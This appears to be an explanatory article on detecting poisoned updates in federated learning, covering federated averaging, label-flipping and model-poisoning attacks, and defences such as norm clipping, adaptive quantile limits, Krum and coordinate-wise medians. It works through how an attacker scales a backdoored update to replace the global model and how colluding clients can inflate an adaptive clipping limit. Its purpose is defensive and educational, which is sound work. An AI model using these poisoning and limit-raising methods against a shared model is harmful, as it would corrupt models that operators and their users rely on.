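# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning: flagging, pausing and setting the alarm threshold

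## How federated training works and what counts as a poisoned update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner's device trains a copy of the model on the data it holds and sends back only the resulting changes. A central server averages those changes into a shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but too private to collect. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the iPhone keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had also described uses in drug discovery, reinsurance and hospital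 records.

Keeping training data off the server protects privacy, but it also prevents the server's operators from checking what a participant trained on, or whether it trained at all. They receive only a list of numbers from each participant, and a participant can send any numbers. Detecting poisoned updates means recognizing, from little more than those numbers, that someone is damaging the shared model.

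### One round of training

The participants are called clients. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the server's copy is the global model. One round of training runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current global model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error on them, makes the change, and goes on to the next batch, usually for a few passes over the data.
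3. The client sends back its update, which is the trained model minus the model it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model.

McMahan and colleagues weight the average by the amount of data behind each update, a rule they call federated averaging:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here wₜ is the global model in round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client k holds, and n is the sum of nₖ over all clients in the round. The original formula averages the returned models instead of the updates, which gives the same result. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, one parameter is 2.00, and their updates to it are +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2. The weighted average is 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.12 = −0.04, so the parameter moves to 1.96. The server has to trust the nₖ that each client reports, so a client can gain influence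 by overstating the size of its dataset, without changing its update.

Most features of federated training depend on who the clients are. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device training, where the clients are phones or other small devices, from cross-silo training, where they are organisations such as hospitals or banks. A typical cross-device population has between a million and ten billion devices, and the server picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each device will probably take part only once, and the server keeps no identifier for it. In any round, 5% or more of the devices drop out because the battery runs low or the wi-fi fails.

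Federated training across a dozen hospitals differs from training across many phones. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) says such groups usually have 2 to 100 organisations, most of them reliable and well equipped. They take part in every round under their own names, so a server can compare a hospital's update with its previous one. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (2026) points out that each participant contributes a large share of the data, and that even these participants drop out because of network trouble, software bugs and power cuts. Losing one hospital in twelve matters far more than losing one phone in a thousand, because that hospital may have the only patients of some kind.

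### Why honest updates differ

Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when each sample is drawn independently from the same source. If the server could assign training examples to clients at random, each client would hold a small representative sample, and honest updates would differ only by chance. Real clients hold non-IID data. A phone contains what one person types, and McMahan and colleagues note that no single user's data will represent the population. The amount of data also varies, because some people use their phones far more than others.

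A toy model shows what this does to the updates. Suppose two hospitals train a model with a single parameter, the predicted length of a patient's stay in days, and the global model currently predicts 6. Patients stay 4 days on average at the first hospital and 8 at the second. If local training moves the parameter halfway towards the local average, the first hospital sends −1 and the second sends +1. Both updates are honest and correct. Their average is zero, so the global model stays at 6, which is the best single answer for the two hospitals together, and both send the same updates again in the next round. Disagreement between honest clients therefore persists even when training succeeds, although it cancels out in the average.

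That cancelling makes the method work, but it also makes updates harder to screen. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observe in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the whole purpose of federated training is to benefit from unusual and even low-quality local data. This means the server should, by design, accept local models that have poor accuracy and differ greatly from the global model.

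### One client among ten

Averaging doesn't limit how far one dishonest client can move the model. Suppose ten hospitals have equal weight. Nine send honest updates between −1 and +1, which add up to 2. The tenth wants the model to predict stays of 26 days instead of 6, a shift of +20. If it sends +20, the average is only (2 + 20) / 10 = 2.2. To get the full shift, it multiplies 20 by ten and subtracts the sum of the other updates, sending 10 × 20 − 2 = 198. The average is then (2 + 198) / 10 = 20. A client that doesn't know the other updates can send 200 and get 20.2, which is surely close enough for its purpose.

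Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general case in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose that the server combines n updates V₁ to Vₙ by any linear rule, that is, by multiplying each update by some fixed non-zero weight λᵢ and adding up the results. Then a single client can make the outcome equal any target U by sending

Vₙ = (1/λₙ) U − Σ (λᵢ/λₙ) Vᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other clients. Substituting this into the rule makes everything cancel except U, and that is the whole proof. The ten hospitals are the case in which every λ is one tenth. Reweighting does not help, whether by dataset size or by any other fixed scheme, since the attacker only has to divide by whatever weight it has. Setting its weight to zero would help, but as Blanchard and colleagues remark, the server would first have to know which client to silence. Their own way out is Krum, a non-linear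 rule that keeps the update lying closest to its neighbours.

The theorem assumes a powerful attacker, a client who is already in the round and knows the combining rule and everyone else's updates. It also doesn't require the attack to be stealthy, and an update of 198 among updates of about 1 is conspicuous. Still, it shows that a plain average has no built-in protection, so any protection has to come from checking the updates or combining them differently.

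### Poisoned, Byzantine, faulty, or only unusual

A strange update need not come from an attacker. The word "Byzantine" comes from an old puzzle in computer science about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors, and engineers use it for a component that may do anything whatever. A Byzantine client is thus an assumption that an analyst makes, a worst case that covers malice and malfunction alike. The other descriptions concern what actually happened at the client. In the length-of-stay model, with the global model at 6, they look like this:

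| Kind of update | What happened at the client | Update sent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but unusual | The hospital treats a rare disease, and its patients stay 30 days on average | +12 |
| Faulty | The records hold hours where the model expects days, so a 4-day stay enters as 96 | +45 |
| Poisoned | Someone wants the model to overestimate stays and chooses the number | +12, or any other |
| Byzantine | The analyst assumes nothing | Any number at all |

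An update can be faulty without an attacker. A broken sensor may report the same reading for a month. A calculation may overflow, when a number grows too large for the computer's format and turns into infinity or the special value "not a number". Under a plain average, one such entry from one client destroys the same entry in the global model. Blanchard and colleagues also list stalled processes and bias in how the data is distributed among the practical causes of Byzantine behaviour.

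In the table, +12 appears twice, once for the hospital with the rare patients and once for the attacker, and no calculation on that number alone can separate them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about faults, that a deliberate attack on overall accuracy and an arbitrary system failure look the same for the purpose of detection. The right response still depends on the cause. A hospital with a units error should get a phone call, an attacker should be excluded, and the hospital with rare patients should stay in because it holds data that the others lack.

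### How attackers poison, and what they want

An attacker can poison an update in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training data, and the client's own unmodified software computes the update from it. A standard method is to flip labels. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker relabels every example of class 3 as class 6, class 2 as class 7, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker has broken into the client's software and writes the update directly.

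Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning because an update that comes out of real training can only contain values that training can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient (the quantity that training uses to decide which way to move a parameter) is always 0 or 1, whatever data goes in. Poisoned data therefore cannot produce a gradient of 7, but a model poisoner can write that value in directly. Model poisoning also requires more access. An attacker can feed a phone bad data without breaking into it, but rewriting its updates means defeating the operating system's security.

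Attackers also have different goals. *DROP* (2025) splits poisoning into attacks that lower overall performance and attacks that add a hidden training objective, which shows up as selective bad behaviour. Shejwalkar and colleagues think the first kind, called general degradation or untargeted poisoning, may go unnoticed for a long time. If a model could have reached 85% accuracy and an attack holds it between 78% and 82%, the operator has no way of knowing that 85% was possible.

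The second kind of poisoned update plants a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier that labelled cars with racing stripes as birds and classified everything else correctly, and a keyboard model that completed a chosen sentence with a chosen word. These are semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a feature that some unaltered inputs already have. Earlier work had mostly used pixel patterns that the attacker must add to an image to trigger the backdoor. Ordinary accuracy testing reveals little about either type, because hardly any test inputs contain the trigger.

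### Model replacement

A backdoor that one client trains into its copy of the model would normally vanish in the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round this with a technique that they call model replacement, which applies the arithmetic of the ten hospitals to a whole neural network. They write the server's step as

new G = G + (η/N) × (sum of the updates),

where G is the global model, N is the total number of clients, in this round or not, and η is a server setting that controls how far each round moves the model. The attacker first trains a model X that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants the new G to equal X. Solving for the update that it has to send gives (N/η)(X − G) minus the sum of the other updates. Near the end of training the honest updates roughly cancel, as in the length-of-stay example, so that last sum is close to zero and the attacker can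 ignore it. It sends

(N/η) × (X − G).

The multiplier N/η is the scaling factor. If η equals N/m, where m is the number of clients in the round, the server takes a plain average and the factor is m. With ten clients in a round, an attacker who wants to shift a parameter from 2.00 to 2.03 sends 0.30 instead of 0.03. A more cautious server uses a smaller η, which requires a larger factor. The image experiment had 100 clients, ten in each round, and η = 1, so the factor was 100. Where the server weights by dataset size, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor as the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's own, so a client with 500 examples out of 10,000 multiplies by 20. An attacker who knows none of these settings can raise the factor a little each round and check how well the backdoor works.

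With model replacement, a single attacker in a single round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%. It then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not change. Data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor in the same single-round test. With repeated attempts in the image task, an attacker who used model replacement and controlled 1% of the clients matched a data poisoner who controlled 20%. In the word-prediction task, which had about 80,000 clients, model replacement reached 50% backdoor accuracy with 8 compromised clients. The number that data poisoning needs for the same result is less certain, because the paper gives 400 in its introduction and 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000, in its results section.

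The image experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because only the attacker's clients held pictures with the trigger feature. According to the paper, when honest clients have similar pictures, the attack still succeeds but the model forgets the backdoor sooner.

### How many clients can an attacker really control?

Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the attacker controls a large share of the clients, often 20% to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, examined whether this is realistic for deployed systems. Gboard has roughly a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. They argue that a realistic ceiling is 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, based on earlier surveys and discussion among practitioners.

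Their reasoning is largely about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent an existing network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to hide from anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with every change in the app. Even 0.01% of Gboard's clients is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at that price, before any engineering. An insider who could reach a tenth of all clients would probably also control the training server, in which case screening the updates would not help.

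At these low shares, with any of three protective rules in place, including a simple limit on the size of each update, their attacks lowered accuracy by no more than about one percentage point on all three datasets. The paper also reports that cross-device training withstands the attacks without protection, but the evidence for this is weaker because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the plain average. In the introduction, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowers accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4%, while in the results section the loss on the same task at the same share is about 2 points.

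The paper acknowledges that under a plain average, a single model poisoner halts all further learning once the server picks it, but argues that this will hardly ever happen. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, it will pick a compromised client about once in 200 rounds, and the handwriting runs lasted 500. With 5,000 picked per round, the top of the range in Avent and colleagues, it will do so in about two rounds in five. The paper also measures harm by the highest accuracy a model reaches under attack, which, read literally, includes accuracy reached before the attacker is first picked. The evidence seems to support relying on simple defences, but not going without any.

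Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out model poisoning at hospitals and banks by argument, without experiments. They reason that contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain the software, and an intruder would have to stay inside for the length of the training. That may well be right about malicious attacks, but it doesn't rule out mistakes such as a units error. A single faulty participant can also make up a much larger share of the clients in this setting, since one bad hospital out of ten is 10% of the clients in every round. The study's experiments cover only general degradation of the model, so they don't show whether backdoors are a threat.

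Later work has not settled the matter. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, side mostly with the sceptics. They re-ran published attacks under more realistic conditions and found that the results became unstable and varied a lot between datasets. Several attacks that had looked strong either stopped working or visibly damaged the model. They also calculated that in a common laboratory set-up, where the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 into a round. This counts against attacks that need several accomplices at a time, but much less against model replacement, which needs only one client in one round.

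Other papers treat higher percentages as realistic. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) considers anything from 0.01% to 10% of clients practical. The upper end is a thousand times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. *XFED* (2026) argues that silent malware, of which real cases exist, could plausibly capture a significant proportion of clients. None of these researchers has measured how many clients an attacker controls in a working system, so designers have to choose a number and justify it. Many seem not to have done so yet, since eleven of the fourteen federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues tabulate have no listed protection against poisoning.

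### The argument for detection

A detector scores each update, or each round as a whole, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A flag on a poisoned update or round is a true positive, and a flag on an honest update or clean round is a false positive. The true positive rate is the share of all poisoned updates or rounds that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all honest updates or clean rounds that it flags. Faulty updates belong to neither count, although operators usually want to know about them.

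The reason for expecting such a detector to work is an argument with three premises:

1. Honest updates fall within a predictable range.
2. Harmful updates fall outside that range.
3. The defender can learn the range from data that the attacker does not control.

If all three premises hold, a server that flags every update outside the range will flag only the harmful ones. The same argument applies whether the range is defined by an update's size, its direction, its distance from other updates, or its effect on the model's accuracy. A low false positive rate depends on the first premise, that honest updates fall inside the range, and a high true positive rate depends on the second, that harmful updates fall outside it. The third is needed because an attacker who can influence the range can widen it until the harmful updates fit inside.

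## Flagging updates by their size

An update's size is the easiest property to check. In the ten-hospital example, the attacker had to send 198, while the honest hospitals sent numbers between −1 and +1. Model replacement also relies on scaling up the malicious update, so an attack that aims to succeed in one round usually stands out by its size. Defences that limit size also assume, as *MARS* (2025) states, that the best model for a backdoor typically lies far from the best model for the main task, so backdoor updates should be much larger than honest ones.

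### What "out of range" means

Before measuring an update, the server can check that it has the same shape as the global model (the same number of parameters in the same arrangement) and that every entry is a finite number. These checks need no threshold, but programmers have to write them separately from the size check, because in standard computer arithmetic every "greater than" comparison with "not a number" is false. A program that flags any update larger than 5 will therefore accept one whose size is "not a number". An update of infinite size exceeds any limit, but a program that tries to shrink it to the limit divides infinity by infinity, which also gives "not a number".

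The server computes a norm for each well-formed update. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. The update (3, −4) has an L2 norm of 5 and an L-infinity norm of 4. The two can differ greatly in a large model. An update that changes a million parameters by 0.1 each has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 but an L2 norm of 100. The L-infinity norm is therefore good for finding a single corrupted entry, while the L2 norm measures how far the update moves the whole model.

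An update is out of range when its norm exceeds a limit. The simplest limit is one fixed before training, but a good value is hard to choose because the size of honest gradients varies between clients and between rounds, as *Adap DP-FL* (2022) shows. The alternative is to learn the limit from the norms in earlier rounds.

### Clipping, zeroing and rejection

The server can do three things with an update that exceeds the limit. The table shows the result of each for the update of 198, with a limit of 2. The other nine hospitals' updates add up to 2, as before.

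| Response | What enters the average | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 198 | 20 |
| Clipping | 2 | 0.4 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rejection | Nothing, and the server divides by nine | 0.22 |

Clipping multiplies every entry by the limit divided by the norm. With an L2 limit of 2, the update (3, −4) becomes (1.2, −1.6), which points in the same direction but is shorter.

Zeroing and rejection have similar effects here because only one update is affected, but the difference grows with the number of flagged updates. A zeroed update keeps its weight, so heavy zeroing pulls the average toward zero, according to the documentation for TensorFlow's *tff.aggregators.zeroing_factory*. If a badly chosen limit zeroed the updates from six of ten hospitals, the model would move only 40% as far as the average of the other four updates. Rejection would let it move the full distance, but based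 on only four hospitals' updates.

The choice between clipping and removal depends on how often the flags are wrong. The hospital with the rare disease sends +12. Clipping reduces this to +2, so the hospital still moves the model toward fitting its patients, with a sixth of the influence, while zeroing or rejecting the update would remove that influence entirely. But clipping also lets an attacker keep the largest update that the limit allows. At +2 per round, one attacker among ten hospitals moves the average by 0.2 each time and needs 100 rounds to shift the model by 20, or more if the honest hospitals' updates move it back.

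### Learning the limit from earlier rounds

TensorFlow Federated is an open-source library for federated learning. Its guide, TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning*, recommends limits that adapt during training by a method called quantile matching, which it credits to Andrew and colleagues. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data falls, so four fifths of the norms lie below the 0.8 quantile. The server keeps an estimate Q of the quantile it wants, and after each round it applies this rule:

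new Q = Q × exp(−rate × (share of clients at or below Q − target share))

Suppose the target share is 0.8, the rate is 0.2 and Q is 1. If only six clients in ten have norms at or below 1, the exponent is −0.2 × (0.6 − 0.8) = 0.04, and Q rises to 1.04. If all clients do, the exponent is −0.04 and Q falls to 0.96. Q stops changing on average once the share matches the target. The server needs only the number of norms above Q, which makes the method compatible with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can infer one participant's data from the result.

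TensorFlow Federated uses quantile matching twice, with different settings:

| Setting | Zeroing | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L-infinity | L2 |
| Starting estimate Q | 10 | 1 |
| Target share | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Rate | ln 10, about 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Limit applied | 2Q + 1 | Q |

TensorFlow's *tff.learning.robust_aggregator* applies zeroing and then clipping, both of which are on by default. Its stated aims are limited to handling corrupted data through zeroing and outliers through clipping. The high rate lets the zeroing estimate adapt quickly, and the factor of 2 and the extra 1 keep the limit somewhat above the largest values seen so far. According to the guide, the exact target for clipping matters little as long as the learning rates are well tuned, although a very low target may require a higher server learning rate.

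With these settings, about 20% of honest updates exceed the clipping limit by design once the estimate has settled, so clipping alone is little evidence that an update is poisoned. The library reports the limit and how many updates exceeded it, according to TensorFlow's *tff.aggregators.clipping_factory*. The limit is more informative to watch, because it adjusts after any disturbance, bringing the share of clipped updates back toward 20%.

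### How clients can raise the limit

Quantile matching uses the update norms of all clients, including any hostile ones, so the assumption that the attacker does not control the defender's data can hold only while the share of hostile clients stays below some limit.

For zeroing, that share is small. Suppose 10% of clients always stay above Q. Then at most 90% are at or below it, the target is 98%, and the estimate grows each round by at least

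exp(−ln 10 × (0.90 − 0.98)) = 10^0.08 ≈ 1.20.

At 20% a round, Q grows tenfold in 12.5 rounds. Values between Q and 2Q + 1 still pass, so the attackers can send updates of 1.5Q in every round, and the count of zeroed updates stays at zero while the limit rises. If Q starts at 1, the limit starts at 3. After 25 rounds, Q is 100 and the limit is 201, which would let the original update of 198 through.

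A fault can do the same without any attacker. Suppose the hospital with the units error, one client in ten, keeps sending +45. If Q starts at 1 again, the server zeroes the hospital's update for 17 rounds. By then Q has passed 22 and the limit has passed 45, so the server stops zeroing the update. Q can fall by only 4.5% a round, even when every client is below it. If the hospital corrects its records after those 17 rounds, Q will take about 68 more rounds to return to 1.

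The clipping limit is much more robust. With a target of 0.8 and 10% of clients always above Q, the estimate settles where 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%, of the honest clients are below it. The attackers can therefore raise the limit only from the honest clients' 80th percentile to their 89th. In the example of the faulty hospital, clipping would still cut +45 to about the size of a large honest update. The limit keeps rising only if more than 20% of clients stay above it, and even then it rises slowly. Three colluding hospitals in ten would raise it by 2% a round, doubling it in about 35 rounds.

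In general, attackers can raise the estimate indefinitely once their share exceeds one minus the target, which is 2% for zeroing and 20% for clipping. If Shejwalkar and colleagues are right that attackers control at most 0.1% of phones, attackers in a large phone network would stay below both limits. In a group of ten hospitals, a single attacker is 10% of the participants, which exceeds the limit for zeroing.

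A limit set at the median update norm would remain reliable even if almost half the clients were malicious. With an average, a single malicious client could raise the limit far above the honest norms. For example, nine norms of 1 and one of 991 have an average of 100. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median norm of one round as the limit for the next, although its purpose is privacy. A median limit has the drawback of clipping half of the honest updates in every round.

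Another option is to learn the limit and then freeze it. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), the estimated median update size for a British English keyboard model stabilised, so the limit could be fixed at 5. Letting the limit adapt throughout training was riskier, and the German model trained this way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The paper links such failures to the privacy noise that the system also added, so clipping without noise may be less fragile. Attackers can't raise a frozen limit after calibration, but somebody has to recalibrate it when new clients change the normal update size.

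### Who applies the limit

TensorFlow Federated applies zeroing and clipping on the clients, before they send their updates, because the server cannot measure the norm of a single update under secure aggregation. This cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Since both steps run on the clients, *tff.learning.secure_aggregator* can keep them.

A check on the client works as long as the client's software is intact. It will catch the hospital with the units error and constrain a data poisoner, but a model poisoner can skip it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can trust actively malicious machines to regulate themselves. A malicious client could also misreport its norm, which would help to raise the limit even if its actual update looked harmless. It also knows the current limit, because the server has to send the limit to every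 client that applies it.

A server can measure the size of each update if it sees individual updates. Otherwise, it needs a cryptographic proof that each one is within range.

Even if every client obeys the limit on update size, a client can gain influence over a weighted average by overstating its number of examples. The library clips each update before multiplying it by the reported number. Suppose nine hospitals report 100 examples each and a tenth falsely reports 9,100. The tenth then has 91% of the weight, and its clipped update of +2 moves the model by 1.82 instead of 0.2. An unweighted average, which the library also offers, prevents this, as would a cap on the reported number.

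### Do norm limits stop backdoors?

The most influential evidence in favour comes from Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They trained a network to read handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, each with about 100 images, and the server picked 30 writers per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, honest clients could hold the same images with correct labels.

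Sun and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the limit. Such an attacker never exceeds it, so the attack works equally well whether the server ignores oversized updates or clips them. The attacker trained its backdoored model under a constraint that kept the final, scaled-up update within the limit. With one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients, Sun and colleagues tried limits of 3, 5 and 10. Because the server averaged updates from 30 clients, the attacker could shift the model by at most 0.1, 0.17 or 0.33 per round.

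In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary digits. A limit of 5 did not stop it, though adding a little random noise to every parameter helped. Honest and harmful updates were thus fairly close in size, and the useful limit lay just above the honest range. TensorFlow's default clipping limit, the 0.8 quantile, would have settled below 2 for honest clients here, which is tighter than the limit that worked. Sun and colleagues offered no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise, and they noted that their attack might not be the best one possible.

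*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the experiment on digits, where a limit of 5 with added noise cut the backdoor's accuracy from about 88% with no defense to 16%. Results on text were weaker. On Reddit comments, a limit of 10 left three different backdoors at 60% to 70%. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, a limit of 15 left the backdoor at 43%, or 35% with noise.

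Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tested clipping updates and adding noise on a word-prediction task. Their attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round (50 out of 1,000). Clipping limits low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the harshest test, which assumed an attacker who knows the size limit and sees all honest updates before sending its own. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one such client out of 20 could plant a backdoor at any limit that still let the model learn properly. The backdoor worked on 90.5% of the inputs meant to trigger it, compared with 99.6% without a defence, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 87.9%. Most real attackers would know far less than this. The attacker's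 5% share of clients is also 500 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning on phones, though it is a low share for a group of hospitals.

These findings are consistent if norm limits mainly prevent fast attacks, which is roughly what *RoFL* (2021) concludes. An attacker can still succeed under norm limits by taking part repeatedly and targeting rare inputs, but this takes many more resources than a one-round attack. The assumption that harmful updates are larger than honest ones therefore holds only for fast attacks. Norm limits still give useful protection for little computation, and researchers continue to propose them. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), for example, lists clipping as a lightweight partial defence worth testing next.

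### Setting the limit from the current round

A server that sees every update can avoid learning from the past. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, propose a method called Adaptive Robust Clipping. The operator assumes that at most f of the n clients are hostile, where f is less than half of n. In each round the server sorts the updates by L2 norm and computes

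k = 2 (f/n) (n − f), rounded down.

It then clips the k largest updates to the norm of the next largest. With ten hospitals and f = 1, the formula gives 1.8, which rounds down to k = 1. The server shrinks the update of 198 to the size of the second-largest update, which is at most 1, and the average is then 0.3 or less.

The attackers cannot push this limit above the largest honest norm. When f is less than half of n, k is at least f. The k + 1 largest updates therefore number more than f, so at least one of them is honest. The limit is the smallest norm in that group, so it cannot exceed the honest update's norm. The server also computes the limit afresh each round, so attackers cannot raise it gradually. This protection can fail if f is set below the actual number of attackers. If f is 1 and two hospitals both send updates with a norm of 198, the server clips one to the size of the other,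 which changes nothing.

Allouah and colleagues use Adaptive Robust Clipping before a robust aggregation rule, not before a plain average. Such rules guarantee that the squared error of the result, measured against the honest average, is at most a constant times the spread of the honest updates. Allouah and colleagues prove that clipping to any fixed limit destroys this guarantee. For example, suppose all ten hospitals send +5 and the limit is 2. The spread is zero, so the guarantee requires a result of exactly 5, but clipping produces 2. Adaptive Robust Clipping preserves the guarantee, with a constant up to three times as large.

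Fixed limits also fail in practice. In one test, handwritten digits were spread very unevenly over ten honest clients, alongside three attackers. A fixed limit of 2 worked against attackers who reversed the sign of their updates but failed completely against those who flipped labels. On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 17 clients and very uneven data, Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks against each rule and recorded the worst result. Adaptive Robust Clipping raised this worst-case accuracy from 40.7% to 60.5% for a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and from 13.7% to 62.7% for a median. Training without an attacker reached 70%.

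The method helps most when clients' data differ strongly or attackers are numerous. In milder conditions, it performs about as well as no clipping. The gains also depend on good initial parameters. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied the model's initial parameters by five, accuracy fell to around 10% with or without the method, and ordinary training without attackers did similarly badly. All of these tests measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the method would stop a backdoor whose updates are no larger than honest ones.

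## Flagging updates that differ from those of other clients

An update of ordinary size passes a size check but can still harm the model by moving it in the wrong direction. A server that sees individual updates can also compare them with one another. This assumes that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble each other more than they resemble poisoned ones. The comparison usually needs no data on the server, but it becomes less reliable as honest clients' updates differ more from one another.

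### Removing a client or limiting everyone's influence

Detection and robust aggregation both compare clients' updates with one another. A detector flags the clients whose updates look wrong, and the server leaves those updates out. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far any small group of clients can move the result, and it doesn't need to identify any suspicious clients.

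With a detector, the operator can see which hospital to contact, and the average doesn't change in rounds without flags. However, a wrong flag excludes an honest hospital. Robust aggregation flags no hospital, but it changes the result in every round, including the many without an attack. Strictly speaking, only detectors have true and false positive rates, though researchers often calculate them for robust rules too by counting every ignored update as a flag.

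In the earlier example of ten hospitals, nine send honest updates of −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3, +0.4, +0.6, +0.8 and +1.0, which average 0.22, and the attacker sends 198.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed the Krum rule to replace the average. The operator first chooses f, the largest number of attackers among the n clients that the rule should withstand. The server then works as follows.

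1. For each update, it computes the squared L2 distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these, which gives the update's Krum score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the global model and ignores the rest.

With ten hospitals and f = 1, each score covers the seven nearest neighbours. For the update of +0.3, these are the updates from −0.4 to +1.0, and the score is 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 1.53. This is the lowest of the ten scores, so the model moves by 0.3. The update of 198 scores about 273,000.

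A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers working together can defeat it. Suppose eight hospitals send updates close to 0, one attacker sends 900 and the other sends 100. The total for 100 is 8 × 100² + 800² = 720,000, and for an honest update it is about 100² + 900² = 820,000, so the rule picks 100. Krum with f = 2 adds up only the squared distances to an update's six nearest neighbours. An honest update has seven honest neighbours, so its score stays near zero, while the update of 100 scores about 60,000.

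Krum's original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of clients, so it allows three attackers among ten clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises the limit to just under half, or four among ten, by counting one more neighbour in each score. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that, with this change, the squared error is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the spread of the honest updates. That factor is 6.75 for one attacker among ten and 18 for four, so the guarantee weakens as the number of attackers grows or the honest updates differ more.

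The original proof also assumes IID data, so that honest updates are independent estimates of one true gradient, and it requires their typical distance from that gradient to stay below a certain fraction of the gradient's length. Under the formula of Blanchard and colleagues, that fraction for ten clients is about a fifth with one attacker and a ninth with three. The nine honest hospitals' updates typically differ from their average by more than twice its size, far above either limit. Larger training batches reduce chance variation between updates, but not the variation caused by real differences between hospitals' patients.

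Krum also keeps only one client's update and wastes the rest. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead. Both methods require computing the distance between every pair of updates, which means 45 comparisons for ten hospitals and about 12.5 million for a round of 5,000 phones.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues studied in 2018, treat each parameter separately. For each one, the server sorts the n values that the clients sent. The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two if n is even. For the trimmed mean, the server drops the b highest and the b lowest values and averages the rest.

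For the ten hospitals, the median is (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35, and the trimmed mean with b = 1 is 0.34. Both would stay the same if the attacker sent a million instead of 198. The median stays within the honest range as long as fewer than half of the clients are attackers. For the trimmed mean, b must be at least the number of attackers. If a second hospital also sent 198 and b were still 1, one of the two values would remain after trimming and add about 25 to the average.

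Neither rule identifies which client sent a poisoned update, because the server may drop a client's value for one parameter and keep it for the next. Working on one parameter at a time can also hinder learning on non-IID data. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average moves every parameter by a third, but the median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing from them. This may partly explain why the median did so poorly on very uneven data in the tests by Allouah and colleagues.

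### Comparing directions

The cosine similarity of two updates measures how closely their directions match. It is their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their L2 norms. It equals 1 when the updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying an update by ten does not change its cosine similarity to other updates.

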